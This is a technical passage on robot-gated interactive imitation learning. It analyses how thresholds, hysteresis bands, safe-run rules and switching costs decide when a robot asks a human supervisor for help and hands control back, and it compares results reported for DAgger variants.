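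Requiring below-average discrepancy is a fairly lenient test, because a few large disagreements pull the average up. If the discrepancies follow an exponential distribution, for example, 63% of them are below the mean. The risk condition is harder to meet, because by definition about half of the robot's ordinary steps fail it. If a task has a difficult middle stage, the supervisor may have to bring the robot through it before the risk drops far enough.

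The experiments with one score removed show how much this matters. The table gives the average length of an intervention during training, excluding the initial demonstrations, and the robot's success rate when it works without help after training.

| Gate | Ring: steps per intervention | Ring: success | Stacking: steps per intervention | Stacking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 4.6 | 24% | 4.7 | 3% |
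| LazyDAgger | 12.1 | 48% | 14.9 | 40% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 10.8 | 49% | 7.7 | 31% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 42.6 | 49% | 51.9 | 8% |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 49.4 | 73% | 27.4 | 52% |

With novelty alone, interventions were about as long as LazyDAgger's in the ring task and half as long in the stacking task. Adding the risk condition made them between 3.6 and 6.7 times as long. But long interventions did not guarantee a good policy. In the stacking task, the risk-only gate had the longest interventions and one of the worst success rates, probably because it made only 37 requests and often made none in states that the robot needed to learn.

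Users who want shorter interventions can replace the median with a higher percentile, as Hoque and colleagues suggest. They should also make sure that the software recalculates the discrepancy limit after every episode, because the description of the algorithm includes this update but the pseudocode leaves it out. If the limit stays at the value calculated from the first demonstrations, which the policy has already learned to copy, it may be too strict for the harder states that come later.

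AIM, which learns to predict when an expert would step in, uses only the first condition. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, an intervention ends once the squared distance between the two actions is no greater than its average over the expert's data. As in LazyDAgger, requesting help and handing back control depend on different quantities, so the robot can call the expert back immediately if the predicted value is high.

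### TubeDAgger's band around the expert's path

TubeDAgger uses the robot's distance from the centre of a precomputed tube of expert states to decide both when the expert takes over and when the robot resumes control. To build the tube, a program runs the expert from many starting positions and, for each moment of the episode, fits an ellipsoid meant to contain the states the expert can reach, with a target probability of 80% in the experiments. The robot asks for help when the distance exceeds β₊ tube radii, and the expert hands back control when it is below β₋ radii.

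Because both thresholds apply to the same score, a false alarm from a separate classifier can't call the expert back immediately after a hand-back. The score also doesn't change when the policy is retrained. But it measures where the robot is, not whether its next action is right. A robot that makes a mistake near the centre of the tube gets no help until the mistake takes it past the request threshold.

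The tube also depends on timing. A robot that does everything correctly but five seconds late may be outside the ellipsoid for that moment and ask for help it doesn't need. *TubeDAgger* lists this as a limitation and adds that the tube can be a poor fit. A tube that is too narrow leaves the expert in control almost all the time, which turns the method into ordinary behavioural cloning, while one that is too wide makes the robot stop asking for help before it has learned the task well.

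The paper reports far fewer switches than with LazyDAgger, but its two tables of switch counts disagree. Both give the number of switches before the robot could solve the task alone.

| Task | LazyDAgger, main text | TubeDAgger, main text | LazyDAgger, appendix | TubeDAgger, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 242 | 186.5 | 171.5 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 536.2 | 84 | 316 | 30.5 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 2,327.2 | 0 | 118 | 0 |
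| Inverted pendulum | 1,426.4 | 31.6 | 94 | 0 |

On Ant, the reduction is 23% according to the main text and 94% according to the appendix. The tables must come from different runs or different ways of counting, and the paper doesn't specify which. The main text gives means, but the appendix can't be giving medians of the same runs for the inverted pendulum, because a mean and median of the same numbers never differ by more than one standard deviation. LazyDAgger's figures there are 1,426 and 94, and the standard deviation is 221 in one table and 202 in the other. A third table lists between 0 and 3.5 expert actions over the same period, which is impossible with hundreds of switches unless the unit isn't single actions.

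Both sets of counts favour TubeDAgger on all four tasks, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. A robot that learns faster also has less time to switch, so counting switches until the task is solved mixes learning speed with switching frequency. A count of zero means the robot reached the required reward before any switch, so it doesn't show whether the method prevents chattering. With the best thresholds for each method, TubeDAgger's reward was 8% higher than LazyDAgger's on the double pendulum, but 3% lower on Ant and 10% lower on HalfCheetah.

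The paper's test of four threshold pairs is more useful for choosing a band. Each reward summarises five runs, and higher is better.

| Hand-back threshold β₋ | Request threshold β₊ | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7,763 | 7,338 | 6,226 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 7,897 | 5,192 | 4,751 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 7,754 | 4,365 | 5,564 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4,320 | −340 | 1,347 | 511 |

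The narrowest band, from 0.9 to 1, gave the worst reward on these tasks and on the two others tested. The last two rows differ only in the hand-back threshold, so the lower reward here comes from handing back control too early. Reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4,067 on Ant, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs and went well in others.

Handing back at 0.9 radii leaves the robot close to the edge of the tube. The recorded intervention ends before the expert has shown the rest of the way back to the centre, so the robot may never learn that part. The paper's sweep of LazyDAgger's thresholds, described earlier, also suggests this. These results show that the hand-back threshold affects learning, but they don't show how many switches a wider band saves, because the paper doesn't give switch counts for each pair of thresholds.

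### Choosing the width

The band should be wider than the score's random fluctuations. To see by how much, suppose that the score varies around β_H itself, the worst place for chattering, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The robot then asks for help with a probability of one half at each step, so it keeps control for two steps on average. If q is the probability that a single score falls below β_R, the supervisor keeps control for 1/q steps on average. Each such cycle includes two switches, so the long-run averages are:

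switches per step = 2 / (2 + 1/q) 

supervisor steps per step = (1/q) / (2 + 1/q)

| Width of the band | Average intervention, in steps | Switches per 100 steps | Supervisor steps per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 1s | 6.3 | 24 | 76 |
| 2s | 44 | 4.4 | 96 |
| 3s | 741 | 0.3 | 99.7 |

A band of two standard deviations removes more than 90% of the switches. The last two columns always add up to 100, so each avoided switch adds exactly one supervisor step. Widening the band therefore saves time whenever L is above 1. The long interventions in the last row occur only if the score never moves away from β_H. Normally the supervisor resolves the difficulty and the score falls, but if the score stays high for another reason, a wide band can keep the supervisor in control indefinitely.

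In the trace at the start of the section, the five scores at steps 2 to 6 have a standard deviation of 0.034. Setting β_R two standard deviations below 0.5, at about 0.43, results in two switches and five supervisor steps. Real scores are often similar from one step to the next, so they can stay low for several steps and then rise again. In that case the band should be somewhat wider, or the score should have to stay low for a minimum time.

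This calculation applies directly only if both thresholds use the same score. For a gate like LazyDAgger's, β_R also has to be larger than the supervisor's own inconsistency. Suppose β_H corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05, and a driver's steering varies by about 0.03 when the same situation comes up twice. Even a robot that had learned perfectly would meet a β_R of 0.005 only by luck. Hoque and colleagues set β_R to a tenth of β_H on two simulated tasks, where trained policies supervised. With human supervisors, they set it to a quarter of β_H in the ring task and equal to β_H in the cloth-folding trials.

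*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses quantiles to set both thresholds for a two-armed robot without tuning either by hand. It scores the robot's camera images and planned movements by comparing them with those in successful runs. The robot asks for help if either score is among the worst 5% of those from held-out expert demonstrations, and it takes control back only when neither is among the worst 30%. The software computes the scores separately for each direction of handoff because it searches only the current stage of the task while the robot is in control, but all stages while the operator is.

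A user can check a proposed β_R on the robot's successful runs by counting how many ordinary steps score below it. If only one in ten does, and the scores are roughly independent, the supervisor will wait about ten steps after solving the problem before control returns. At 2 seconds a step, this adds 20 seconds of unnecessary work to each intervention. Tang and Zhi's robot checks the scores 30 times a second while the operator is in control, so ten checks would take only about a third of a second.

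Hoque and colleagues recommend starting with β_R equal to β_H and lowering β_R until further gains in performance no longer justify the extra supervisor actions. Lowering β_R is a safer way to widen the band between the thresholds than raising β_H, which leaves more of the robot's errors uncorrected.

If the supervisor's time is fixed, lowering β_R also reduces the number of requests the supervisor can answer. Suppose it lengthens interventions from 5 to 15 steps. With six minutes available per hour and L = 5, the supervisor can answer about 7 requests an hour instead of 12. If the short interventions were ending too early, several of the 12 were repeat requests about the same problem, so little is lost. But if they were solving the problem, the robot must handle about five more difficulties an hour on its own.

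### Signs that the band is too narrow or too wide

The clearest sign that the band between the two thresholds is too narrow is frequent new requests soon after hand-backs. If the chance of a request is 1% per robot step, about 10% of hand-backs should be followed by another request within ten steps by chance. If 40% are, the supervisor is probably returning control too early. Many interventions of only one or two steps also suggest this.

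Repeated requests can also come from a faulty request score, which a wider band won't fix. The supervisor's first actions after a request help to identify the cause. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these actions to adjust the request threshold. It lowers the threshold if the supervisor starts by undoing the robot's last movement, which means the request came too late, and raises it if the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions, which means the request came too early. The same comparison can be applied to a request made just after a hand-back. An undone movement suggests that the robot got control back before it was ready, while close agreement suggests a false alarm.

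TimelyDAgger has no hand-back threshold because the expert always finishes the episode. This prevents chattering, since there is at most one request per episode, but the expert has to do all the remaining work, including parts the robot can already do.

If the band between the two thresholds is too wide, interventions last longer than they need to. To check for this, the user can count for how many steps the robot and supervisor agreed before the robot regained control, and how many interventions ended only because the episode did. If either number is high, the hand-back rule is too strict. The extra steps take up the supervisor's time and fill the training data with situations the robot already handles.

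Tang and Zhi produced both problems in a test in which their robot had to open the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp would fail, and in ten others they left it in place. They compared their gate with versions of LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger adapted to the same robot. RND-DAgger uses a single novelty threshold for handoffs in both directions.

| Gate | Failures that led to a timely request | Correct hand-backs after those requests | Undisturbed runs with a needless request |
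|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger, adapted | 4 of 10 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, adapted | 8 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 9 of 10 |

The adapted LazyDAgger never handed back control in the disturbed runs, because the robot's proposals stayed far from the operator's actions throughout the recovery. RND-DAgger did hand back control, but small rises in novelty then crossed the same threshold again and recalled the operator. Its reported precision implies about 50 requests in the ten disturbed runs, of which only eight were useful. Fifty was the most the test allowed, since each run stopped after five handoff cycles. Making RND-DAgger wait longer before each hand-back produced six correct hand-backs but did not reduce the number of requests.

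This was a small test of one movement, run by the designers of the winning gate, and LazyDAgger might have done better with a higher β_R. However, it requested help in time in four of the ten runs. In the other six, the grasp failed, and changing β_R would not have helped.

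## Minimum control periods and explicit switching costs

A hysteresis band works only if the gate score moves clearly from one side of the band to the other. Designers can also limit switching by time, either by giving each intervention a minimum length or by requiring several safe scores in a row before the robot resumes control. Another approach assigns a penalty to each switch and calculates when the benefit of switching outweighs it.

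### Minimum lengths and safe runs

The simplest rule keeps the supervisor in control for at least M steps after each request, regardless of the score. The robot acts for at least one step between interventions, so control can switch at most twice in every M + 1 steps. With M = 19, that is at most 10 switches per 100 steps, compared with 50 for a single threshold when the score fluctuates around it.

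A fixed minimum control period does not depend on whether the difficulty is over. If the difficulty lasts 30 steps, the robot may get control back before it ends. If the request was needless, the supervisor still has to act for 19 steps.

Under a safe-run rule, the supervisor instead keeps control until the score has stayed below the threshold for W steps in a row, and one high score restarts the count. This helps when the score is often wrong. In the earlier example of a ten-step difficulty and a classifier with a 20% error rate, requiring two safe steps in a row raises the chance that the supervisor keeps control throughout from 11% to 73%, and requiring three raises it to 95%. The gain is smaller if the classifier's mistakes tend to occur on consecutive steps. AIM lacks this protection, because in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* a single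 step of agreement ends the intervention.

Waiting for W safe steps in a row takes extra supervisor time after the difficulty has passed. If a share s of ordinary steps score as safe, independently of each other, the average wait is (1 − s^W) / (s^W(1 − s)) steps.

| Ordinary steps that score as safe | Average wait, W = 5 | Average wait, W = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.2 steps | 35 steps |
| 95% | 5.8 steps | 73 steps |
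| 90% | 6.9 steps | 226 steps |
| 50% | 62 steps | over 2 billion steps |

A long run is therefore practical only if almost all ordinary steps score as safe. The user should also choose W in seconds and convert it to steps, because thirty steps take three seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second but a minute for one that takes two seconds per step. For the slower robot, a wait of 35 steps would lengthen a five-step intervention to 40 steps. A supervisor with six minutes available per hour and a switch latency of L = 5 could then answer 3.6 requests an hour instead of 12.

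### RND-DAgger's safe-run rule

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) tests a safe-run rule as part of RND-DAgger. The method's novelty score is the error one network makes in predicting the output of another, which has random, fixed weights. The predictor learns from states in the training data, so its error is small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. The robot asks for help when the error exceeds a threshold, set to twice the average training-data error in all three test tasks. Under the safe-run rule, the robot resumes control after the error stays below the same threshold for W consecutive steps.

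Biré and colleagues call this rule "minimal expert time", but W counts safe steps, so an intervention can last much longer than W. They chose W from seven values between 1 and 50, settling on 30 for a car-racing game and 5 for HalfCheetah and 3D maze navigation. They also added the rule to EnsembleDAgger and to a version of LazyDAgger that measures the action discrepancy at every step instead of predicting it. The table shows how often the supervisor, a program, took control, averaged over eight training runs.

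| Method | Car racing | HalfCheetah | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-DAgger | 368 | 708 | 1,214 |
| RND-DAgger without the safe run | not reported | 1,985 | not reported |
| LazyDAgger | 3,437 | 312 | 1,238 |
| LazyDAgger with a safe run | 759 | 78 | 876 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,785 | 1,452 | 2,871 |
| EnsembleDAgger with a safe run | 77 | 315 | 2,034 |

The rule reduced interventions in every comparison, by 29% to 97%. In HalfCheetah, it cut RND-DAgger's interventions by 64%. The trained policy's reward was 2,490 with the rule and 2,432 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

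These results don't show how much supervisor time the rule takes, because each round of training continues until the supervisor has supplied a fixed number of actions. The rule groups those actions into fewer, longer interventions. In the racing game, the supervisor acted for 16,664 steps in total, with at most 45 per intervention. Of those 45, 30 had to be safe steps, so about two thirds of the supervisor's steps were in states scored as familiar.

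In HalfCheetah, requiring a run of safe steps on top of LazyDAgger's two thresholds led the supervisor to take control exactly once per episode and never give it back. A lower hand-back threshold makes safe steps rarer, and the table of waiting times shows how quickly the required run then becomes unreachable. The paper also lists LazyDAgger's request threshold for this task as zero, which, taken literally, would keep the supervisor in control even without the run requirement. EnsembleDAgger had the same problem in the racing game, and both cases would look like successes to a user who counted only switches.

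A limit on the length of an intervention would expose this problem. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes a similar timer for plant alarms, which raises an alarm again if it has stayed active for a set period. A robot could likewise alert the user when an intervention runs unusually long, so that someone checks the hand-back rule.

A safe run also does nothing about false requests once the robot has control, as Tang and Zhi's test of RND-DAgger showed.

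Implementations should follow the paper's description of the method, not its printed pseudocode. The pseudocode resets the count of safe steps to zero whenever the robot acts, and calls the supervisor whenever the count is below W. The robot would get one step of control and then lose it for at least W steps. The count should reset only when the score exceeds the threshold.

### Waiting to ask and waiting to hand back

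A delay can also come before the request. Diff-DAgger, for example, sometimes waits for two high scores in a row. This filters out brief peaks, but the robot keeps acting while it waits, and any errors it makes go uncorrected. A delay before handing back control instead takes more of the supervisor's time.

Engineers who design plant alarms use both kinds of delay. An on-delay waits for several high readings in a row before raising an alarm, and an off-delay waits for several normal readings before clearing it. They also use hysteresis bands, which they call deadbands. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, by Adnan, Izadi and Chen, derives the average time that alarms with deadbands and delays take to go off after a fault begins. Adnan's *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (2013) gives separate formulas for each kind of delay.

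In a gate, an active alarm corresponds to the supervisor having control. Let p be the chance of a high score when the robot needs no help, and q the chance when it does need help. If scores are independent and only one of the two delays is used, Adnan's formulas for the error rates reduce to simple powers.

| Rule | Share of ordinary steps with the supervisor in control | Share of difficult steps with the robot in control |
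|---|---|---|
| Ask at the nth high score in a row | pⁿ | 1 − qⁿ |
| Hand back at the Wth safe score in a row | 1 − (1 − p)^W | (1 − q)^W |

Under the first rule, the supervisor is in control only if the last n scores were all high. Under the second, the robot is in control only if the last W scores were all safe.

A band needs two more numbers, because some scores fall between the thresholds. Let p_H and p_R be the shares of ordinary scores above β_H and below β_R, and q_H and q_R the same shares in difficult states. The supervisor is then in control for p_H / (p_H + p_R) of ordinary steps, and the robot for q_R / (q_H + q_R) of difficult ones. When a difficulty begins, the robot acts for this many steps on average before the supervisor takes over:

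[p_H·q_R + p_R(1 − q_H)] / [q_H(p_H + p_R)]

The next table compares the rules for p = 0.01 and q = 0.8. In the row for the band, 90% of ordinary scores and 5% of difficult ones fall below the hand-back threshold.

| Rule | Ordinary steps with the supervisor in control | Difficult steps with the robot in control | Robot steps before the first takeover | Switches per 100 difficult steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
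| One threshold, no delay | 1.0% | 20% | 0.25 | 32 |
| Lower hand-back threshold | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.25 | 9.4 |
| Ask at the third high score | 0.0001% | 49% | 3.8 | 20 |
| Hand back at the third safe score | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.25 | 1.3 |

Waiting to ask for a takeover almost eliminates needless supervisor control, but the robot acts in about half of the difficult steps. At 2 seconds a step, the robot continues for more than seven seconds before the first takeover. Waiting to ask also doesn't stop the chattering, because a single low score still ends the intervention. Waiting to hand control back removes most of the switches and nearly all of the robot's time in difficult states, but it triples needless supervisor control from 1% to 3%.

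A delay before asking is still tempting because it can prevent many alarms, as two studies of other kinds of alarm show. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an analysis of 316,688 hospital alarms in which a 2-second delay would have removed 25% of them and a 5-second delay 49%. Staff would also have learned of real emergencies 2 or 5 seconds later. In *Wireless Gas Leak Detection and Localization* (2026), a longer confirmation window reduced false alarms but slowed detection. The most balanced setting found 55 of 60 leaks and gave seven false alarms in three days, but took 108 seconds on average to raise the alarm.

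Adnan's design example shows how easy it is to underestimate this delay. The example requires the same number of readings, n, to raise and to clear an alarm, and aims for a missed-alarm rate of at most 3% and an average delay of at most 6 readings. Increasing n from 1 to 4 cuts the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates from 25% to 2.6% each, and the thesis gives the delay at n = 4 as 5.0 readings. But the error rates are based on a standard deviation of 2 for faulty readings, while the delay is based on a variance of 2. With a standard deviation of 2 throughout, the same formula gives a delay of 7.1 readings, which exceeds the limit of 6.

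A lockout blocks new requests for a while after a hand-back. Like a delay before asking, it makes the robot wait for help if a new problem arises. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026) describes a similar rule in a wireless system for detecting movements, where each alarm starts a period in which monitoring pauses and no other alarm can occur. A robot's software can shorten the wait by continuing to compute the score during the lockout and ending the lockout early if the score rises far above β_H.

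### Why a switching charge produces a band

The rules so far limit switching regardless of whether a particular switch is worthwhile. Assigning a cost to each switch makes that comparison explicit. Let Q_H be the value of supervisor control in the current state and Q_R the value of robot control. Each value covers everything from this step to the end of the task, including the cost of later switches, and assumes that all later choices are optimal. Switching to the supervisor costs K_H, and switching back costs K_R.

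While the robot is in control, keeping it there is worth Q_R, and calling the supervisor is worth Q_H − K_H. The robot should therefore ask for help only if:

Q_H − Q_R > K_H

While the supervisor is in control, continuing is worth Q_H, and handing back is worth Q_R − K_R. Control should therefore return to the robot only if:

Q_R − Q_H > K_R

Let Δ = Q_H − Q_R, the advantage of supervisor control. Control goes to the supervisor when Δ is above K_H, goes to the robot when Δ is below −K_R, and stays where it is in between. The interval between these limits is a hysteresis band of width K_H + K_R. If switching has no cost, both limits are zero and the band has zero width.

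A four-step task shows how this works. The second column gives the benefit of having the supervisor act instead of the robot at each step, counting both the mistakes avoided and the supervisor's time. The switching cost is 2 per switch, and the benefits don't depend on who acted earlier.

| Step | Immediate benefit of the supervisor | Q_H | Q_R | Δ | Best choice if the robot has control | Best choice if the supervisor has control |
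|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | supervisor | supervisor |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | robot | supervisor |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | robot | supervisor |
| 4 | −6 | −6 | 0 | −6 | robot | robot |

The calculation runs backwards from the last step. At step 4, a supervisor who has control should hand it back, which costs 2. At step 3, Q_H is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. At step 2 it is −1 + 1 = 0, and at step 1 it is 3 + 0 = 3.

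If the robot starts in control, it should ask for help at step 1 and take over again at step 4, for a total of 3 − 1 + 3 − 4 = 1. Following the immediate benefit at each step would require four switches and give 6 − 8 = −2, which is worse than never asking for help. At steps 2 and 3, the best choice depends on who already has control, as it does inside any hysteresis band.

To use this result in a gate, the user has to translate Δ into the gate score. Suppose the score is the risk of failure, r, and the advantage of supervisor control is 50r − 10, measured in supervisor steps. If the switching cost is 5 steps, the robot should ask for help when r is above 0.30 and resume control when it is below 0.10. With no switching cost, both thresholds would be 0.20. The switching cost therefore raises the request threshold and lowers the hand-back threshold, so the robot acts alone at some risks where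 it would otherwise have asked for help.

### Learning when a switch is worth its cost

*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns such a policy from experience. It minimises the sum of three costs at each step: the cost of what happens in the environment, the cost of whoever is in control, and a switching cost if control has just changed. If a supervisor action costs 1, robot control costs 0 and a switch costs L, the last two terms add up to the supervisor burden B = L·C + D. The first term accounts for the robot's mistakes, which the burden formulas leave out.

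Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated three-lane road with ten steps per episode. The penalty was 2 for driving onto grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine driver had trained on roads without other cars. The simulated human driver judged the cells ahead with random error but did better in traffic. With added penalties of 0.1 per switch and 0.2 per step of human control, the algorithm learned within about 3,000 episodes to leave the machine in control on quiet roads and switch to the human in heavier traffic. Without these two added penalties, it switched to the human more often in heavy traffic.

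Because both penalties changed together, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing switches. The switching penalty was also low, at 0.1. That equals the penalty for half a step of human control, whereas a supervisor with L = 5 loses five steps to each switch.

The algorithm's total regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible switching policy, provably grows more slowly than the number of steps. The average regret per step therefore eventually approaches zero, though this may take a very long time. With about 1,900 possible states and the constants in the proof, the bound for the simulation's 200,000 steps is thousands of times larger than the highest regret possible. In the simulation, the algorithm learned much faster than the bound guarantees, and about as fast as a standard reinforcement learning method. It did clearly better than that method when ten teams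 with different human drivers shared what they learned about the road.

The theory assumes that the set of states is finite and that the drivers' policies stay fixed. A robot that retrains after every few episodes violates the second assumption, since Q_R changes with each new policy. Balazadeh and colleagues also did not account for differences in reaction time or test the algorithm with people.

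Errors in the estimated values can bring chattering back. A band based on switching costs is as wide as the sum of those costs, regardless of how noisy the estimates are. With K_H = K_R = 5, the band is 10 units wide. If the estimate of Δ fluctuates around the request limit with a standard deviation of 10, the band is one standard deviation wide, and the earlier calculation gives about 24 switches per 100 steps. Averaging the estimate over several steps reduces the noise but delays requests.

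A switching charge also doesn't enforce a budget. If the robot performs badly enough, switching is worthwhile even with a high charge, and the supervisor may get more requests than they can answer. The user can raise the charges until the supervisor's workload in trial runs fits the time available, but has to repeat the tuning when the policy changes.

### Choosing a rule

| Method | What the user needs to know | What it guarantees | How it fails |
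|---|---|---|---|
| Second, lower threshold | How much the score fluctuates | No switch while the score stays inside the band | The supervisor keeps control if the score never falls far enough |
| Minimum intervention of M steps | How long a recovery usually takes | At most two switches in M + 1 steps | Control can return during a longer difficulty, and every needless request costs M steps |
| W safe steps before hand-back | How often ordinary steps score as safe | No hand-back after fewer than W safe scores in a row | The intervention may never end if safe scores are too rare |
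| n high scores before asking | How long harmless peaks last and how quickly errors do damage | No request for a peak shorter than n steps | The robot keeps acting wrongly while the gate waits |
| Lockout after hand-back | How long the robot can safely go without help | A minimum time between requests | New errors during the lockout go uncorrected |
| Charge for every switch | The value of each kind of control in every state, and the cost of errors in supervisor time | The lowest total cost, if those values are right | Wrong values cause bad switches, and noisy ones cause chattering |

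For a robot that is still learning, a short safe run is usually the easiest of these to add, because it needs only the score the gate already computes. Three steps are a reasonable start if nearly all ordinary steps score as safe. If fewer than about nine in ten do, the user should raise the hand-back threshold before lengthening the run. A switching charge is more useful once the policy is fixed and a simulator can supply the many episodes needed to estimate the values. A delay before asking is suitable only if the robot can pause while it waits or a few wrong actions are easy to undo.

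## How many errors a request budget leaves undetected

A robot can stay within its request budget and rarely chatter while still making most of its mistakes without requesting help. Simple arithmetic gives the smallest number of undetected errors that a budget allows. The actual number also depends on how well the gate distinguishes wrong actions from right ones.

### From a request rate to an error count

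Let p be the share of the robot's decisions that are wrong. Let s be the gate's sensitivity, the share of wrong decisions that trigger a request, and let f be the share of correct decisions that trigger one (one minus the specificity). If each request covers one decision, the request rate q and the undetected error rate u are:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

u = p(1 − s)

The requests that fall on errors can't outnumber all requests, so ps is at most q. It follows that:

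u = p − ps ≥ p − q

If the budget is smaller than the error rate, at least p − q of all decisions are undetected errors, however good the gate is. Combining the first two equations gives the exact figure:

u = (p − q) + (1 − p)f

With a fixed budget, every false request leaves one more error undetected. The table applies this to 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong.

| Gate | Requests | Errors caught | False requests | Undetected errors |
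|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Random | 20 | 1 | 19 | 49 |
| 80% sensitivity | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 45 |

With 20 requests, even a perfect gate leaves 30 errors undetected, and only a larger budget or a better robot can reduce that number. With 100 requests, the budget exceeds the number of errors, so a perfect gate would leave none undetected. The actual gate misses ten, which a better gate could catch without extra requests.

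When errors are rare, most requests are false alarms even if the gate is fairly accurate. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that, in a test on a physical robot, caught 8 of 11 failed attempts at a stove task and raised a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 73% and its false-alarm rate 12.5%, though both are rough estimates from so few attempts. At those rates, if a robot failed 50 of 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 36 of the failures and raise about 119 false alarms. About three in four requests would be unnecessary, and about 14 failures would go undetected.

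The floor assumes that each request deals with one error. If errors come in runs of five and the supervisor stays for the whole run, the 50 errors in the example form only ten runs, and 20 requests could cover them all. A user should therefore count each unbroken run of errors once, the same way requests are counted.

### Why errors in sequence do more harm

The calculation also treats p as fixed, but an uncorrected error can make the next one more likely, which adds the most undetected errors when the budget is tightest. Suppose that after an undetected error, the chance that the next decision is wrong rises from 5% to 50%. Each undetected error then leads to an extra 0.45 errors on average. A perfect gate with only 20 requests has none left for these extra errors, so the number of undetected errors, u, satisfies u = 30 + 0.45u and rises from 30 to about 55. The gate with 80% sensitivity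 catches four out of five of the extra errors, so its count rises only from 10 to 11, for about four more requests.

Long tasks increase the difference too. If undetected errors were independent and occurred in 3% of decisions, a run of 100 decisions would have about a 5% chance of containing none. At 1%, the chance would be 37%. Robots recover from some mistakes by themselves, so actual success rates would be higher than this, but the difference between the two budgets could still be large.

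An error can also count as detected even when the request comes too late to help. Li and colleagues measured this delay for Reward-DAgger, which requests help when task progress drops or stalls. They scored each gate setting by averaging the share of failed runs that triggered a request and the share of successful runs that did not. On one simulated task, the fastest setting that scored at least 80% triggered in failed runs after an average of 18% of the maximum run length, while the fastest that scored 95% took 39%. The higher-scoring setting misses fewer failed runs or interrupts fewer successful ones, but takes about twice as long to request help.

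How much this delay matters depends on how long a failure stays recoverable. *RESCUE* (2026) measures this period and compares it with when monitors raise alarms. According to the paper, the length of the period depends on what the intervention can do and how much time the task has left. A dropped block may stay recoverable for the rest of the task, while a person may have only a moment to prevent a spill.

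### Requests and failures in the ring task

In the ring-threading experiment, Hoque and colleagues tested each robot after training, in 20 attempts with a supervisor available and 100 without help. In the table, the average number of requests covers only successful attempts, as in the paper, and the total covers all 20.

| Gate | Requests per successful attempt | Total requests | Success with help | Success without help |
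|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 4.00 | 81 | 17 of 20 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.73 | 30 | 11 of 20 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 1.35 | 27 | 20 of 20 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 1.39 | 30 | 18 of 20 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.33 | 12 | 12 of 20 | 49% |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 1.15 | 23 | 20 of 20 | 57% |

In the table, methods that made fewer requests did not always fail more often. LazyDAgger made fewer than half as many requests as SafeDAgger, and its robot failed nine times, compared with three for SafeDAgger. But ThriftyDAgger made slightly fewer requests than LazyDAgger, and its robot never failed.

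Raising an existing gate's threshold or using a better gate can reduce requests. With a higher threshold, the gate makes fewer false requests but also catches fewer errors. Each threshold gives one point on a curve of undetected errors against requests, so raising it moves the robot along that curve. A better gate gives errors higher scores relative to correct actions, so it has a different curve and catches more errors at the same request rate.

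Part of the difference between SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger comes from the request threshold, which was higher for LazyDAgger (0.015 against 0.008). The two systems also had different hand-back rules, and each gate had trained its own policy. SafeDAgger's robot performed much worse on its own, so there were more errors for its gate to catch. With 20 attempts per gate, a gap of 17 to 11 would also arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two systems were equally reliable.

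Comparing each robot's success with and without help partly accounts for differences between the policies. LazyDAgger's robot failed 52% of the time alone and 45% with help, so help prevented only about 13% of its failures. The same calculation gives 80% for SafeDAgger, 80% for novelty alone, 22% for risk alone and 100% for ThriftyDAgger. These estimates are rough. A robot that fails one time in seven would still complete 20 attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so ThriftyDAgger's perfect score doesn't show that help prevents every failure.

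The fairest comparison of gates is between LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger's novelty-only version. Both made 30 requests, and their robots performed about equally well alone. The robot succeeded 18 times with the novelty-only version and 11 times with LazyDAgger, despite the supervisor acting for fewer steps with the novelty-only version (237 versus 290). A gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because this is one of many pairs in the table that could be singled out. The hand-back rules also differed, so the gap may not come entirely from better-placed requests.

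The risk-only gate made the fewest requests and prevented few failures, but its budget was large enough to prevent more. The robot fails 51% of the time without help, so it should fail about ten of 20 attempts. The gate made 12 requests, and one well-timed request in each of those ten attempts could have been enough. The averages imply that eight of the 12 requests came in the eight attempts that still failed. The help may have come too late or ended too soon, or the robot may have made a second error without requesting help.

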